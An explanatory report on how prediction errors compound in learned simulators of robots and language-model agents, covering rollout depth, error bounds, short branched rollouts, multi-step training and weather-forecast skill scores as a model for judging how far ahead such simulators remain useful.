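# How far ahead a learned simulator can be trusted to foresee an agent's failures

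## What is a learned simulator, and what is it asked to foresee?

A learned simulator is a model trained on data to predict what happens after an agent acts. Developers feed its predictions back into it to simulate how a robot, a vehicle or a language-model agent (a language model that works through a task by calling software tools) would behave over many steps. They do this mainly to find failures before the agent acts in the world. The predictions are imperfect and each one is the starting point for the next, so a long simulated run usually deserves less trust than a short one. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, have not settled how much less trust it deserves, or how long a run can be before it is no longer informative about the real agent.

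Researchers usually call such a model a "world model", a term they also use for many other things. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. This report uses the fairly narrow definition that Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) give in *World Model for Robot Learning*, where a world model is a predictive model of how an agent and its surroundings change under the agent's actions. A model that only generates plausible video doesn't meet this definition. If its videos show a cup landing safely on the shelf whatever the robot's arm does, nobody can use them to find out how the arm drops cups.

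### One cup, three predictions

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses a loop to explain the basic vocabulary, which comes from reinforcement learning. An agent's actions change the state of the world. The state is a complete description of the world at one moment, including every object, position and speed. The agent never has access to the whole state. It receives observations, such as camera images or sensor readings, and acts again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network.

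For example, a robot arm lifting a cup onto a shelf may drop it on the way. (All the figures in this example are invented.) We can describe the state with two numbers, the height of the gripper and how far the cup has slipped down between its fingers. The cup falls once it has slipped 10 mm. The arm can raise the gripper by 5 cm or squeeze harder, and its policy is to squeeze if the slip has reached 4 mm and raise the gripper otherwise.

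The simulator starts from a state that sensors recorded on the real arm, with height and slip both at zero. The policy raises the gripper, and the simulator predicts a slip of 1 mm, where the real cup would have slipped 2 mm. The policy and the simulator both take the predicted 1 mm as their next input. The policy raises the gripper again, and the simulator predicts a total slip of 2 mm, where two real raises would have produced 5 mm. After a third raise, the simulator predicts a total slip of 3 mm, with the cup safe at a height of 15 cm. The real cup would have slipped 10 mm by then and fallen to the floor.

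A run like this, in which each prediction becomes the input to the next, is called a rollout. Its depth is the number of predictions, which is three here. Only the first prediction started from a true state, and its error of 1 mm is the one-step error.

A tester can produce a rollout in two ways. In open loop, the tester replays recorded actions in the simulator. If somebody had driven the real arm through three raises and lost the cup, replaying those commands would expose the simulator's error at once, because the recording would end at 10 mm and the simulator at 3 mm. In closed loop, the policy chooses each action from what the simulator shows it, as it did above. Errors are then harder to detect, because the real and simulated arms may take different actions. On the real arm, the policy would have seen a 5 mm slip after two raises and squeezed, which might well have saved the cup. In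 the simulator, the slip never got that large, so the policy did not squeeze.

Testing a policy requires a closed loop because the tester wants to know what the policy will do next. *PiL-World* (2026) describes a typical closed loop for robot arms, in which the last image the simulator generates goes back to the policy, and the policy outputs its next batch of actions.

### State vectors, video and text

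Simulators differ in what they predict, and this limits which failures can turn up in them at all.

The simplest kind of learned simulator predicts a state vector, a list of numbers. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained one for ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. It reads the last 32 states and commands, predicts the next state, adds that prediction to its history and repeats. They trained walking policies on sequences of a hundred such predictions, then ran the policies on the physical robot. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, analyzed the published model and lists the 45 numbers in its state: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. Because the state includes no camera image or terrain, it can reflect a stumble but not a child standing in the robot's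 path.

Video simulators predict what a robot's cameras would record. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one that Google DeepMind's robotics team made by training Veo 2, a general video generator, further on robot data. Given the current image and a sequence of planned robot poses, it generates the images that follow, from four cameras at once. Developers of self-driving cars have similar systems, and some are hybrids. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes OmniDreams, which generates only the sensor images, while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics.

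World Labs would probably not call a pure video model a simulator. In its taxonomy, a simulator outputs a physically faithful state, while a model that outputs pixels for people to look at is a "renderer", which puts visual plausibility ahead of physical accuracy. Using "simulator" more widely is convenient because developers do use video models to simulate, but the video can look plausible and still be physically wrong. In one generated clip from the Veo study, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another.

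The third kind predicts text. An agent that books flights or edits code receives replies from tools and messages from users, and a large language model (LLM) can generate both. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator that checks whether a tool call is valid, generates a realistic reply and keeps an estimate of the task's state so that later replies can agree with earlier ones, for example by still showing a cancelled booking as cancelled. *Gecko* also mentions benchmarks that simulate airline and shop customers. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a second LLM answers a coding agent's tool calls in place of the live systems. To keep its replies realistic, OpenAI gave it the code repository as it stood at the time and a database of earlier calls and replies.

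### Why developers simulate, and what they want to learn

Real robot trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back by hand each time. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gives this as a main reason why physical testing scales badly. In a simulator, the tester can set the starting positions and reset them quickly. Real trials can also do damage. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that testing cars or aircraft in the real world can be too dangerous during development. Similarly, a coding agent tested with live tools can change real files, and OpenAI calls such testing potentially dangerous.

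Learned simulators are also used for scenes that rarely occur or that nobody would want to stage. The Veo team edited photographs of ordinary tabletops to add hazards, then used the simulator to predict what the robot would do. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand. The team rebuilt the scene with props, and the real robot did the same.

Learned simulators also have the least training data for rare scenes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* observes that safety-critical failures may never appear in a fixed training dataset. A model trained only on successful lifts, for example, has no examples of a falling cup. Some developers therefore add failures deliberately. The training data for *PiL-World* include both successful demonstrations and failed attempts by human operators. This should help a simulator predict the kinds of failure in its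 data, but it is less clear how it affects predictions of other kinds.

"Foreseeing failures" can mean four different things, and much confusion comes from running them together:

- **An example of a failure.** Is there any lift in which the arm drops the cup? Engineers call the search for one falsification.
- **A ranking of policies.** Which of two policies drops fewer cups?
- **A failure rate.** How many cups does the arm drop in a thousand lifts?
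- **Evidence that failures are absent.** Can the developer tell a customer that the arm will not drop the cup?

A simulator can be good at one of these and poor at another. The Veo simulator ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low for all of them. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a new one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model. OpenAI scores its simulation separately on whether it missed a new kind of misbehaviour, whether it got the direction of a change right, and how close it came to the actual rate.

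The absence of failures is the hardest thing to show, even with a perfect simulator. Corso and colleagues note that when testers can only run a system and watch it, proving that it has no failures may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of runs. Further runs without a failure only raise confidence that there are none.

### Counting depth

Depth is the number of times a simulator's output has been fed back in as input. It differs from the rollout lengths that studies report in seconds, actions or tool calls. Many simulators predict the result of a whole batch of actions, often called a chunk, at once, so a rollout can contain far more actions than predictions.

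Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark for robot world models, give the conversion. If an episode may last at most $H$ actions and each call to the simulator covers $K$ of them, the rollout needs at most

$$\text{depth} = \lceil H/K \rceil$$

calls, where the brackets mean rounding up. It needs fewer if the episode ends early.

*Ctrl-World* (2025), a video simulator for a robot arm, takes 15 actions per call, or one second of movement. A 20-second task has $H = 20 \times 15 = 300$ actions, so its depth is $300/15 = 20$ calls. One more action would need a twenty-first call.

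$K$ must be the number of actions the simulator actually uses per call, which may differ from the number the policy plans at once. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), where the simulator predicts touch as well as video, two of the policies plan 32 actions at a time, but the simulator processes them in groups of eight. One plan therefore takes four calls, and the policy can react only after the last of them. In *Ctrl-World*, a policy may instead supply fewer actions than the simulator's batch of 15, in which case the system fills the batch with dummy actions and discards the predictions for them. A policy that supplied ten at a time would need 30 calls for the same 20 seconds.

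| Simulator | Actions per second | Actions per call | Depth of a 20-second rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, state vector | 50 | 1 | 1,000 |
| *Physical Canvas*, video and touch | 10 | 8 | 25 |
| *Ctrl-World*, video | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Depth is mainly useful for comparing shorter and longer runs of the same simulator. The table does not rank the simulators, because a call that generates a full second of video from three cameras has much more to get wrong than one that predicts 45 numbers a fiftieth of a second ahead. Sometimes depth cannot be calculated. The Veo study, for example, reports eight-second episodes and one-second policy chunks but does not state how many actions a single call of the video model covers.

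The natural way to measure depth in a text simulator is to count each reply it invents as one prediction. OpenAI says a single run of a coding agent can depend on hundreds of tool calls, so a fully simulated run could be hundreds of predictions deep. OpenAI's basic method for ordinary chat has almost no depth. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls this method a "single-turn approximation". It holds a real conversation fixed and has the new model write only the next reply, so it doesn't need to predict what the user would have answered.

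The depth a simulator is configured to run to is also no evidence that its predictions are reliable at that depth. Singh notes that the evaluation code released with the walking-robot simulator runs it for 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, but this is a setting that could as easily have been 3,680. Jin and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, writing that a configured number of calls "is not an empirical stability horizon". Finding where the predictions stop being useful requires a comparison with what really happened and a standard of usefulness. Singh's standard is a deliberately crude forecast that the robot will stay in its last known state, and the simulator has no skill at any depth where it does worse than that forecast.

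Weather forecasters have long used this kind of test, and their models resemble learned simulators in other ways too. A weather model calculates the atmosphere a few minutes ahead, uses the result as its new starting point, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Like a learned simulator, it runs on its own output, beginning from an imperfectly measured state. Because the forecast date always arrives, weather centres have been able to score their forecasts against the actual weather every day for decades. Learned simulators have no comparable record. The comparison is weakest when it comes to the agent, because a policy in a closed loop changes its actions in response to the simulator's mistakes, while a storm is unaffected by errors in the forecast.

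## How do a simulator's errors grow with each step?

Every prediction in a rollout after the first starts from a state that is already somewhat wrong and adds its own error. In the cup example, the simulator adds 1 mm of slip for each of three raises, while the real cup slips by a further 2, 3 and 5 mm. The simulator's one-step errors are 1, 2 and 4 mm, so by the end of the rollout the simulated slip is 7 mm too small.

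This simulator's errors simply add up because it moves every cup by the same 1 mm. Two simulated cups that start 3 mm apart are still 3 mm apart after the next raise. Another simulator might widen that gap to 4 mm or narrow it to 2 mm, and keep widening or narrowing it at every later step. Over a long rollout, how a simulator changes old errors usually matters more than the size of the new ones.

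### Error in the predicted state

Let $e$ be the largest one-step error anywhere along the real run. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which a single prediction can stretch the distance between two states, given the same action. Mathematicians call $L$ the Lipschitz constant. If the rollout is off by $E_k$ after $k$ steps, the next prediction stretches that error to at most $L E_k$ and adds at most $e$:

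$$E_{k+1} \le L E_k + e$$

A rollout starts from a true state, so $E_0 = 0$. It follows that $E_1 \le e$, $E_2 \le e + Le$, and after $H$ steps

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

When $L$ is exactly 1, the sum is simply $He$. Small differences in $L$ have large consequences, but only at depth:

| Depth | $L = 0.95$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
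| 10 | 8.0$e$ | 10$e$ | 12.6$e$ |
| 50 | 18.5$e$ | 50$e$ | 209$e$ |
| 100 | 19.9$e$ | 100$e$ | 2,610$e$ |

At ten steps a tester could hardly tell the three simulators apart. At a hundred steps one simulator's error bound is about 130 times another's. With $L = 0.95$ the error cannot exceed $e/(1-L)$, or $20e$, however long the rollout runs.

A tester can use this bound to rule out a failure. The cup is safe if the predicted slip plus the largest possible error stays under 10 mm. For the cup, $L = 1$ and $e = 4$ mm, so the error after three raises is at most 12 mm. The predicted slip is 3 mm, so the real slip could be as much as 15 mm, and the tester cannot rule out a fall. If the tester had recorded only the first two raises, the largest error in the data would be 2 mm and the bound would be 6 mm. The tester would then conclude that the slip can't exceed 9 mm and the cup is safe, but it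 falls. The mistake is in the estimate of $e$, which has to cover the states just before a failure, and recorded data often lack those states.

The derivation also assumes that both runs take the same actions, as in open loop. In closed loop, $L$ must also account for the policy, and the arm's policy switches abruptly from raising to squeezing at 4 mm. Two cups at 3.9 mm and 4.1 mm get different actions, so there may be no finite $L$.

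### Error in the probability of a failure

Many systems are random, and a tester often wants the probability that something goes wrong within $H$ steps. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that from every state, the simulator's distribution over next states is within total variation distance $e$ of the real one.

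Now imagine running the real system and the simulator side by side from the same state. It is possible to pair their random outcomes so that the two runs part company at each step with probability at most $e$. The probability that they have parted at some point in $H$ steps is then at most $He$. As long as they have not parted, either both runs have failed or neither has. So

$$\left| P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure within } H) - P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure within } H) \right| \le \min(1, He)$$

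*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same limit for the distribution of the state after $H$ steps. With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the simulated and real failure probabilities can differ by up to 0.1, so a simulated failure rate of 2% is compatible with any real rate from 0% to 12%. The limit also holds under a weaker condition, that the error is at most $e$ on average over the states the policy visits at each step, so the simulator can be very inaccurate in states the policy never reaches.

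This bound has no $L$ because total variation counts different outcomes as completely different, however close they are. That makes the bound very pessimistic for simulators that predict numbers. If a raise always causes exactly 2 mm of slip and the simulator always predicts 1.99 mm, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, and the bound is useless after one step. The bound is better suited to systems that are noisy or have few distinct outcomes, such as whether a booking succeeds.

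Reinforcement learning has a closely related result, the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. (The Singh who audited the walking robot is a different person.) It concerns a policy's value, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect, and its usual form discounts a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator predicts them correctly from the state. At step $t$ the state distribution is off by at most $te$, so the value is off by at most

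$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, t e = \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Researchers call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon. It is roughly the number of future steps that still matter, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error grows with the square of this number. The failure bound above grows only in proportion to depth, because a run that has gone wrong can add at most one false failure but can collect a wrong reward at every step from then on.

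The simulation lemma's bound is looser than necessary. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to its use of $te$ to bound the distance between the real and simulated distributions after $t$ steps. That term exceeds 1 once $t$ exceeds $1/e$, but the distance can't. They track the overlap between the distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap, so the distance after $t$ steps is at most $1-(1-e)^t$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the lemma bounds the value error at 99 out of a possible 100, while their version bounds it at about 50.

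No proof can improve on that limit without more information about the system. Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches their limit exactly. In the real system, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever, but in the simulator it has probability $e$ at each step of dropping permanently into a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train the simulator.

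### The growth rate and the horizon law

$L$ describes the worst stretching in any state and any direction. The growth rate, which mathematicians call the leading Lyapunov exponent, describes more typical behavior. It is the average rate at which a small gap between two rollouts widens or narrows. In expanding systems the rate is positive and small gaps grow exponentially, while in contracting systems it is negative and they die out. In neutral systems the rate is zero.

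For an expanding system with growth rate $\lambda$ per step, an initial error reaches a given tolerance after

$$T = \frac{\ln(\text{tolerance} / \text{initial error})}{\lambda}$$

steps. Suppose the initial error is 0.001, the tolerance is 0.1 and the rate is 0.05 per step. Then $T = \ln(100)/0.05$, or about 92 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only $\ln(10)/0.05$, or 46 steps. Halving the growth rate would add 92. (Small errors in a weather forecast also grow, which is why better measurements of today's weather extend forecasts so slowly.)

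This law covers only the error present at the start. A learned simulator also makes a new error at every step, which shortens the horizon considerably. The next table uses the same tolerance of 0.1 but starts from a perfect state and adds a fixed error with each prediction. The assumptions are that the growth rate is constant and that all the errors point in the same direction.

| Growth rate per step | Steps to tolerance, new error 0.001 | Steps to tolerance, new error 0.0001 |
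|---|---|---|
| +0.05 (expanding) | 36 | 79 |
| 0 (neutral) | 100 | 1,000 |
| −0.05 (contracting) | never; levels off near 0.021 | never; levels off near 0.002 |

In a neutral system, a tenfold better simulator is good for ten times the depth. In an expanding one it gains 43 steps.

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) derives these three regimes and tests the horizon law on learned models. Its main theorems are about models with built-in symmetries, but the growth law applies to any smooth model. Wang first trained a network to predict an artificial system with known growth rates. The system's chaotic part had a rate of $\ln 2$, or 0.693, per step, and the network's errors grew at 0.690 to 0.692. Its predictions of that part stayed within tolerance for 3 to 10 steps, depending on how strict the tolerance was, while its predictions of a contracting part stayed within tolerance for all 90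 steps. Wang repeated the test on the Lorenz equations, a standard chaotic system with a growth rate of about 0.906 per unit of time. Three networks trained on these equations had rates of 0.895, 0.919 and 0.977.

A learned model can reproduce the real system's growth rate, but an accurate one-step prediction doesn't guarantee it. On a chaotic system with 40 variables, an ordinary network had a tiny one-step error but a growth rate about 3.4 times too high. Anyone who used that rate in the horizon law would have stopped trusting the network far too early.

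The law did much worse on models that others had trained for control. Wang examined 84 published models from the TD-MPC2 family, which pair a learned simulator with a policy for a simulated body. He gave no horizon for 42 of them because the growth rate was not clearly positive. He was right to withhold one, but in 29 of these models the predictions still drifted from the truth, because each step added new errors rather than because old ones grew. Among the other 42, only 11 had a measured horizon within a factor of 1.5 of the predicted one. In 25, the error typically crossed the tolerance within three steps, before growth could matter. Where the predictions lasted at least five steps, the law did well, with a median ratio of measured to predicted horizon of 0.94, although Wang chose this split after seeing the results.

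The gap between the implied and measured horizons is starkest for V-JEPA 2-AC, a large robot world model from Meta. Its error growth rate of about 0.18 per step implies a horizon of nine steps. On recordings of real robots, however, its typical error was already about 0.63 after one step, against a tolerance of 0.2, so its usable horizon was zero. The error then rose slowly, to 0.77 after eight steps. The growth rate measures how fast small errors grow, so a simulator whose errors are never small needs to be compared with real data instead.

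### Short rollouts from recorded states

The best-known practical response to growing errors is to keep rollouts short. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) proposed model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which uses a learned simulator to produce extra training data for a policy. Earlier methods often ran each rollout from the beginning of the task to the end, so a task of 1,000 steps needed a rollout of 1,000 predictions. MBPO picks a random state that the agent has really visited, runs the current policy in the simulator for $k$ steps from there, and repeats this from other visited states. No prediction in these "branched rollouts" is more than $k$ steps from a true state.

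They tried to derive the best $k$ from theory. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the simulator's error, in total variation, on states that the old, data-collecting policy visited, and let $\epsilon_\pi$ be the difference between the old policy and the new one. With the largest reward set to 1 and the effective horizon written as $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$, they prove that the new policy's true return falls short of its return in branched rollouts by at most

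$$2N\left[(N\gamma^k + 2)\,\epsilon_\pi + k\,(2\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_m)\right]$$

As $k$ grows, the first term shrinks because the branch follows the new policy for longer, and the second term grows because the branch accumulates more simulator error. Inside the brackets, each extra step lowers the first term by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by at least $2\epsilon_\pi$, so the best length is always zero. Taken literally, the theorem is an argument against using a simulator at all.

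The culprit is the $2\epsilon_\pi$ that the second term multiplies by $k$. It is there because the proof makes no assumption about how well the simulator copes with the new policy's states, and so charges the full policy change against it at every step. Janner and colleagues measured this instead. They trained simulators on one policy's data and tested them on a series of later policies. Errors did rise as the policy changed, but less steeply for simulators that had more training data. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the measured error under the new policy, it replaces $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, and one more step is worthwhile as long as

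$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$$

With invented values of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$, the best branch length is about 69 steps for a simulator with an error of 0.05, about ten steps for one with an error of 0.09, and zero once the error reaches 0.1.

Janner and colleagues used even shorter branches in practice. On some tasks, every branch was a single step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they raised the length from 1 to 15 during training, and elsewhere from 1 to 25. Branches of 200 steps on Hopper were accurate enough to learn from but gave worse policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. A fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the environment to match what a leading method without a learned simulator achieved in 3 million. The "real" environment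 in all these tests was itself a physics simulator. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) later refined the idea by adapting the rollouts to an estimate of where the learned simulator is reliable.

Short branches work well for training but only partly solve the problem of finding failures. A 15-step branch can reveal only failures that occur within 15 steps of a recorded state. If a robot's gait takes 200 steps to destabilize, the tester needs recordings from late in that process. Recordings of an old policy may not include the right states, because a new policy may reach failure through states the old one never visited.

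The gap between theory and practice in MBPO is typical. The bounds assume that the largest possible error occurs at every step, in the direction the simulator amplifies most. Real errors vary in size and partly cancel. Total variation also counts differences that don't matter to a tester, such as the exact angle at which a cup comes to rest. Even a bound on the growth rate alone can be loose. Wang computed one that has to hold in every state, and for the Hénon map, a standard chaotic test case, it was 3.16 times the true rate. The resulting horizon would be less than a third of the real one. However, the bounds are reliably pessimistic only if $e$ really is the largest error. If $e$ is estimated from recorded data, they can be too optimistic, as they were for the cup.

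### What measured error curves look like

Because the bounds are so loose, the shape of the error curve has to be measured by experiment. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, asked which features of a control problem most affect how errors grow. They built a system with three state variables and a number, $\rho$, that controls its stability. After a disturbance, the system returns to rest if $\rho$ is below 1 and moves further and further from rest if $\rho$ is above 1. They trained neural networks to predict versions of the system with different values of $\rho$.

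For clearly stable versions of the system, the error fell over the first few steps and then stayed level. As $\rho$ approached 1 the error curves became much steeper, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot sensibly. Random noise in the system also mattered, more than the type of network or the details of its training. Contrary to the common picture, then, errors don't multiply at every step in many systems, and a good simulator of an unstable system may be less useful for predicting many steps ahead than a mediocre simulator of a stable one.

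A simulator whose errors stay small while a system is stable may still predict the system's failures poorly, because many physical failures happen when a stable system becomes unstable. A trotting robot absorbs small disturbances, but once it has begun to topple, a small difference in the angle of its body determines whether it recovers. An error curve measured during normal operation would be flat and would give little idea of how well the simulator predicts a fall.

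*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of network on simple physical scenes such as rolling, spinning and colliding objects. Each model received ten true steps and then predicted the next 90. One model, MoSim, learns equations of motion and works out each new state from the previous one alone. It was very accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially, while the error of the other three changed less over the run. MoSim still had the lowest average error over the 90 steps on three of the four physics tasks with published figures, because its early predictions were so much more accurate. The other models' steadier error may not be a good sign, since Li, Xia and colleagues suggest that these models gradually lose information about the particular run and fall back on a general idea of how such objects move. On the spinning task, the error fell in later steps,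 probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

An error curve averages over runs, so it can hide the fact that a simulator completely misses one cause of failure. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested this with DreamerV3, a widely used world model, and a simulated two-legged walker. They varied the floor's friction from slippery to rough. On a slippery floor, the real gait collapsed and the policy's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. They gave the world model the first five observations from each run and let it continue for 64 steps, or about 1.6 seconds.

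Schäfer and colleagues scored each rollout by how far its motion departed from a simple continuation of the current height and vertical speed. In the physics engine, this score changed with friction because slipping feet disturbed the motion. In the world model's rollouts, the score stayed flat at every friction level, even where the real gait collapsed. They conclude that the model continues a familiar pattern of movement without representing the forces behind it.

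At 16 steps, neither the physics engine nor the world model showed any effect of friction, because slipping takes several footfalls to build up. A tester who used only short rollouts to avoid accumulated error would have missed the problem. The study covers only one walker, one family of models and two of the walker's state variables. Five observations also span less than one stride, so they may not have contained enough evidence of a slippery floor for any simulator to predict the collapse.

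### Training a simulator on its own predictions

Developers usually train simulators to predict one step ahead. The network receives a true state, predicts the next one, and learns from its error, so it never trains on the slightly wrong states it will produce in a rollout. Developers can instead have it predict several steps in a row during training and penalize its errors at every step.

Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics*, use a weighted sum of the errors at each depth:

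$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{h} \alpha_j \times (\text{squared error after } j \text{ steps})$$

The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ gives ordinary one-step training. Some earlier methods only added the model's predicted states to its training data. This method also accounts for how each prediction affects all the later ones. The gains were greatest when the observations were noisy. Without noise, one-step training remained a strong competitor for learning policies. Two earlier studies weighted all depths equally and found improvements only for horizons of up to five steps. Benechehab and colleagues suspect that the equal weights limited the gains.

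Singh's audit of the simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, is the most detailed test of what such training does to error growth. He rebuilt the published model, checked that it matched the released code exactly, and then trained 101 versions with different methods and settings. His data came from one released 200-second recording, made in a physics simulator and divided into ten episodes. In it, the robot trots with a single gait on flat ground and never falls. The results therefore cover only one robot in good conditions, and do not show how well any version would predict a fall.

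To compare training methods, Singh held out each episode in turn, trained on others, and replayed the recorded joint commands in the simulator for 368 steps. The versions trained on single steps had 0.86 times the error of those trained on eight of their own predictions in a row at one step ahead, but 1.8 times the error at 24 steps, 2.6 times at 100, and 5.4 times at 368. A developer who chose by one-step error would have picked the wrong version for nearly any practical use, since the original developers train walking policies on rollouts of 100 steps.

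The growth rates explain the reversal. Singh ran pairs of almost identical rollouts with the same commands and measured how fast they separated. The last column below converts his rates into the factor by which a small gap grows or shrinks over 100 steps (two seconds).

| Steps predicted in a row during training | Growth rate per second | Gap after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.61 | × 3.4 |
| 2 | +0.44 | × 2.4 |
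| 8 | −0.43 | × 0.42 |
| 16 | −1.13 | × 0.10 |
| 32 | −1.38 | × 0.06 |

Training a simulator on its own predictions changed it from one that amplifies errors to one that shrinks them, although the robot, the network and the data were the same. Error growth therefore depends partly on the simulator, not only on the system it imitates, which qualifies the finding of Lambert and colleagues that the system matters most. Of the settings Singh compared, versions trained on 32 steps had the highest error at one step but the lowest at 100 steps.

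A simulator can have a negative growth rate and still predict badly. One that predicted the same standing pose whatever happened would have a very negative growth rate and no value. Singh found less extreme cases. Of 17 simulators that did worse at 100 steps than a forecast of no change, 15 had a growth rate of zero or below. The original developers' model had a positive rate of 0.70 per second but low errors, perhaps because it had learned from about 750 times as much data, possibly including the test episodes.

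A simulator's error at eight steps predicted its error at 100 steps better than its one-step error did. Across 97 simulators, the rank correlation with the 100-step error was 0.84 for the eight-step error and only 0.32 for the one-step error. Among the 57 that were not just compressed copies of others, simulators with lower one-step error tended to have higher error at 100 steps. The eight-step error still measures accuracy only under recorded commands, and in Singh's later experiments more accurate simulators did not reliably produce policies that could walk.

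The errors can also be large. Singh compared training a simulator on eight of its own predictions in a row with teacher forcing, in which the network always predicts from the true previous state. After two seconds, during which the robot travels 1.5 m, the teacher-forced simulator misplaced it by 0.84 m and the other by 0.51 m. Assuming that the robot keeps its last measured velocity was more accurate than either, with an error of 0.45 m. The simulator trained on its own predictions beat that assumption only over the full 7.4 seconds, and the teacher-forced one did not beat it even then.

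## How far ahead does a weather forecast beat having no forecast?

The assumption that a walking robot keeps its last measured velocity is what weather forecasters would call a reference forecast, a simple forecast that any useful one must beat. Their two standard reference forecasts are persistence, which assumes that the weather will stay as it is now, and climatology, which assumes that it will be typical for the place and time of year.

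A forecast has skill if it scores better than the reference forecast. For any score on which lower is better, such as the average error, the usual measure is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the forecast}}{\text{score of the reference forecast}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast that does worse than the reference has a negative skill. With constant velocity as the reference, the better of Singh's two simulators had a skill of 1 − 0.51/0.45 = −0.13 in predicting the robot's position two seconds ahead, and the other had −0.87. The skill horizon is the lead time (how far ahead the forecast reaches) at which skill falls to zero. For a learned simulator, the horizon can also be given as a depth.

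Persistence, which forecasts no change, is hard to beat at short lead times, while climatology, which forecasts the seasonal average, is hard to beat at long ones. Suppose a temperature varies around its seasonal average with variance $\sigma^2$, and today's departure from the average has correlation $\rho$ with the departure some days later. Climatology then has a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ and persistence has $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller only when $\rho$ is above one half. At long lead times $\rho$ is close to zero and persistence has about twice the squared error of climatology, so a tester who compares a long rollout only with persistence is using a baseline that is easy to beat.

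### Scoring probabilities

A realistic single forecast runs into the same problem as persistence. Its squared error also ends up at twice that of climatology, so it starts losing to the plain average while it still contains some information. Weather centres therefore issue an ensemble, several forecasts of the same day from slightly different starting states, and read probabilities from it. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be $x$ or lower, and $y$ is the temperature that then occurs,

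$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if the actual temperature was $x$ or lower, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is the squared gap between the stated probability and this value, added up over all temperatures. It is measured in degrees, and lower is better.

As an invented example, suppose an ensemble has two members, 10 °C and 14 °C, and the day turns out to be 12 °C. Between 10 and 12 °C, $F$ is 0.5 and the truth is 0, which contributes $0.5^2 \times 2 = 0.5$. Between 12 and 14 °C, $F$ is 0.5 and the truth is 1, which contributes another 0.5, so the CRPS is 1 °C. If the climatology consists of four past years with 4, 8, 16 and 20 °C, its CRPS is 2.5 °C, and the ensemble has a skill of 0.6. The CRPS of a single forecast is its absolute error, so a forecast of exactly 16 °C would score 4 °C. Its skill would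 be −0.6, which is worse than using the climatology.

The CRPS is also "strictly proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they really believe.

### The European ensemble against climatology

Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, used this score to measure how far ahead the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was useful. The ensemble had 51 members, calculated from the equations of physics on a grid of about 32 km up to day 10 and 65 km after that. They scored 107 forecasts, each 32 days long, from July 2012 to July 2013. Their reference forecast was an ensemble of 100 stretches of real weather from the same season in the previous 20 years. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble's average CRPS was no longer significantly lower than the reference's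 at the 99% level.

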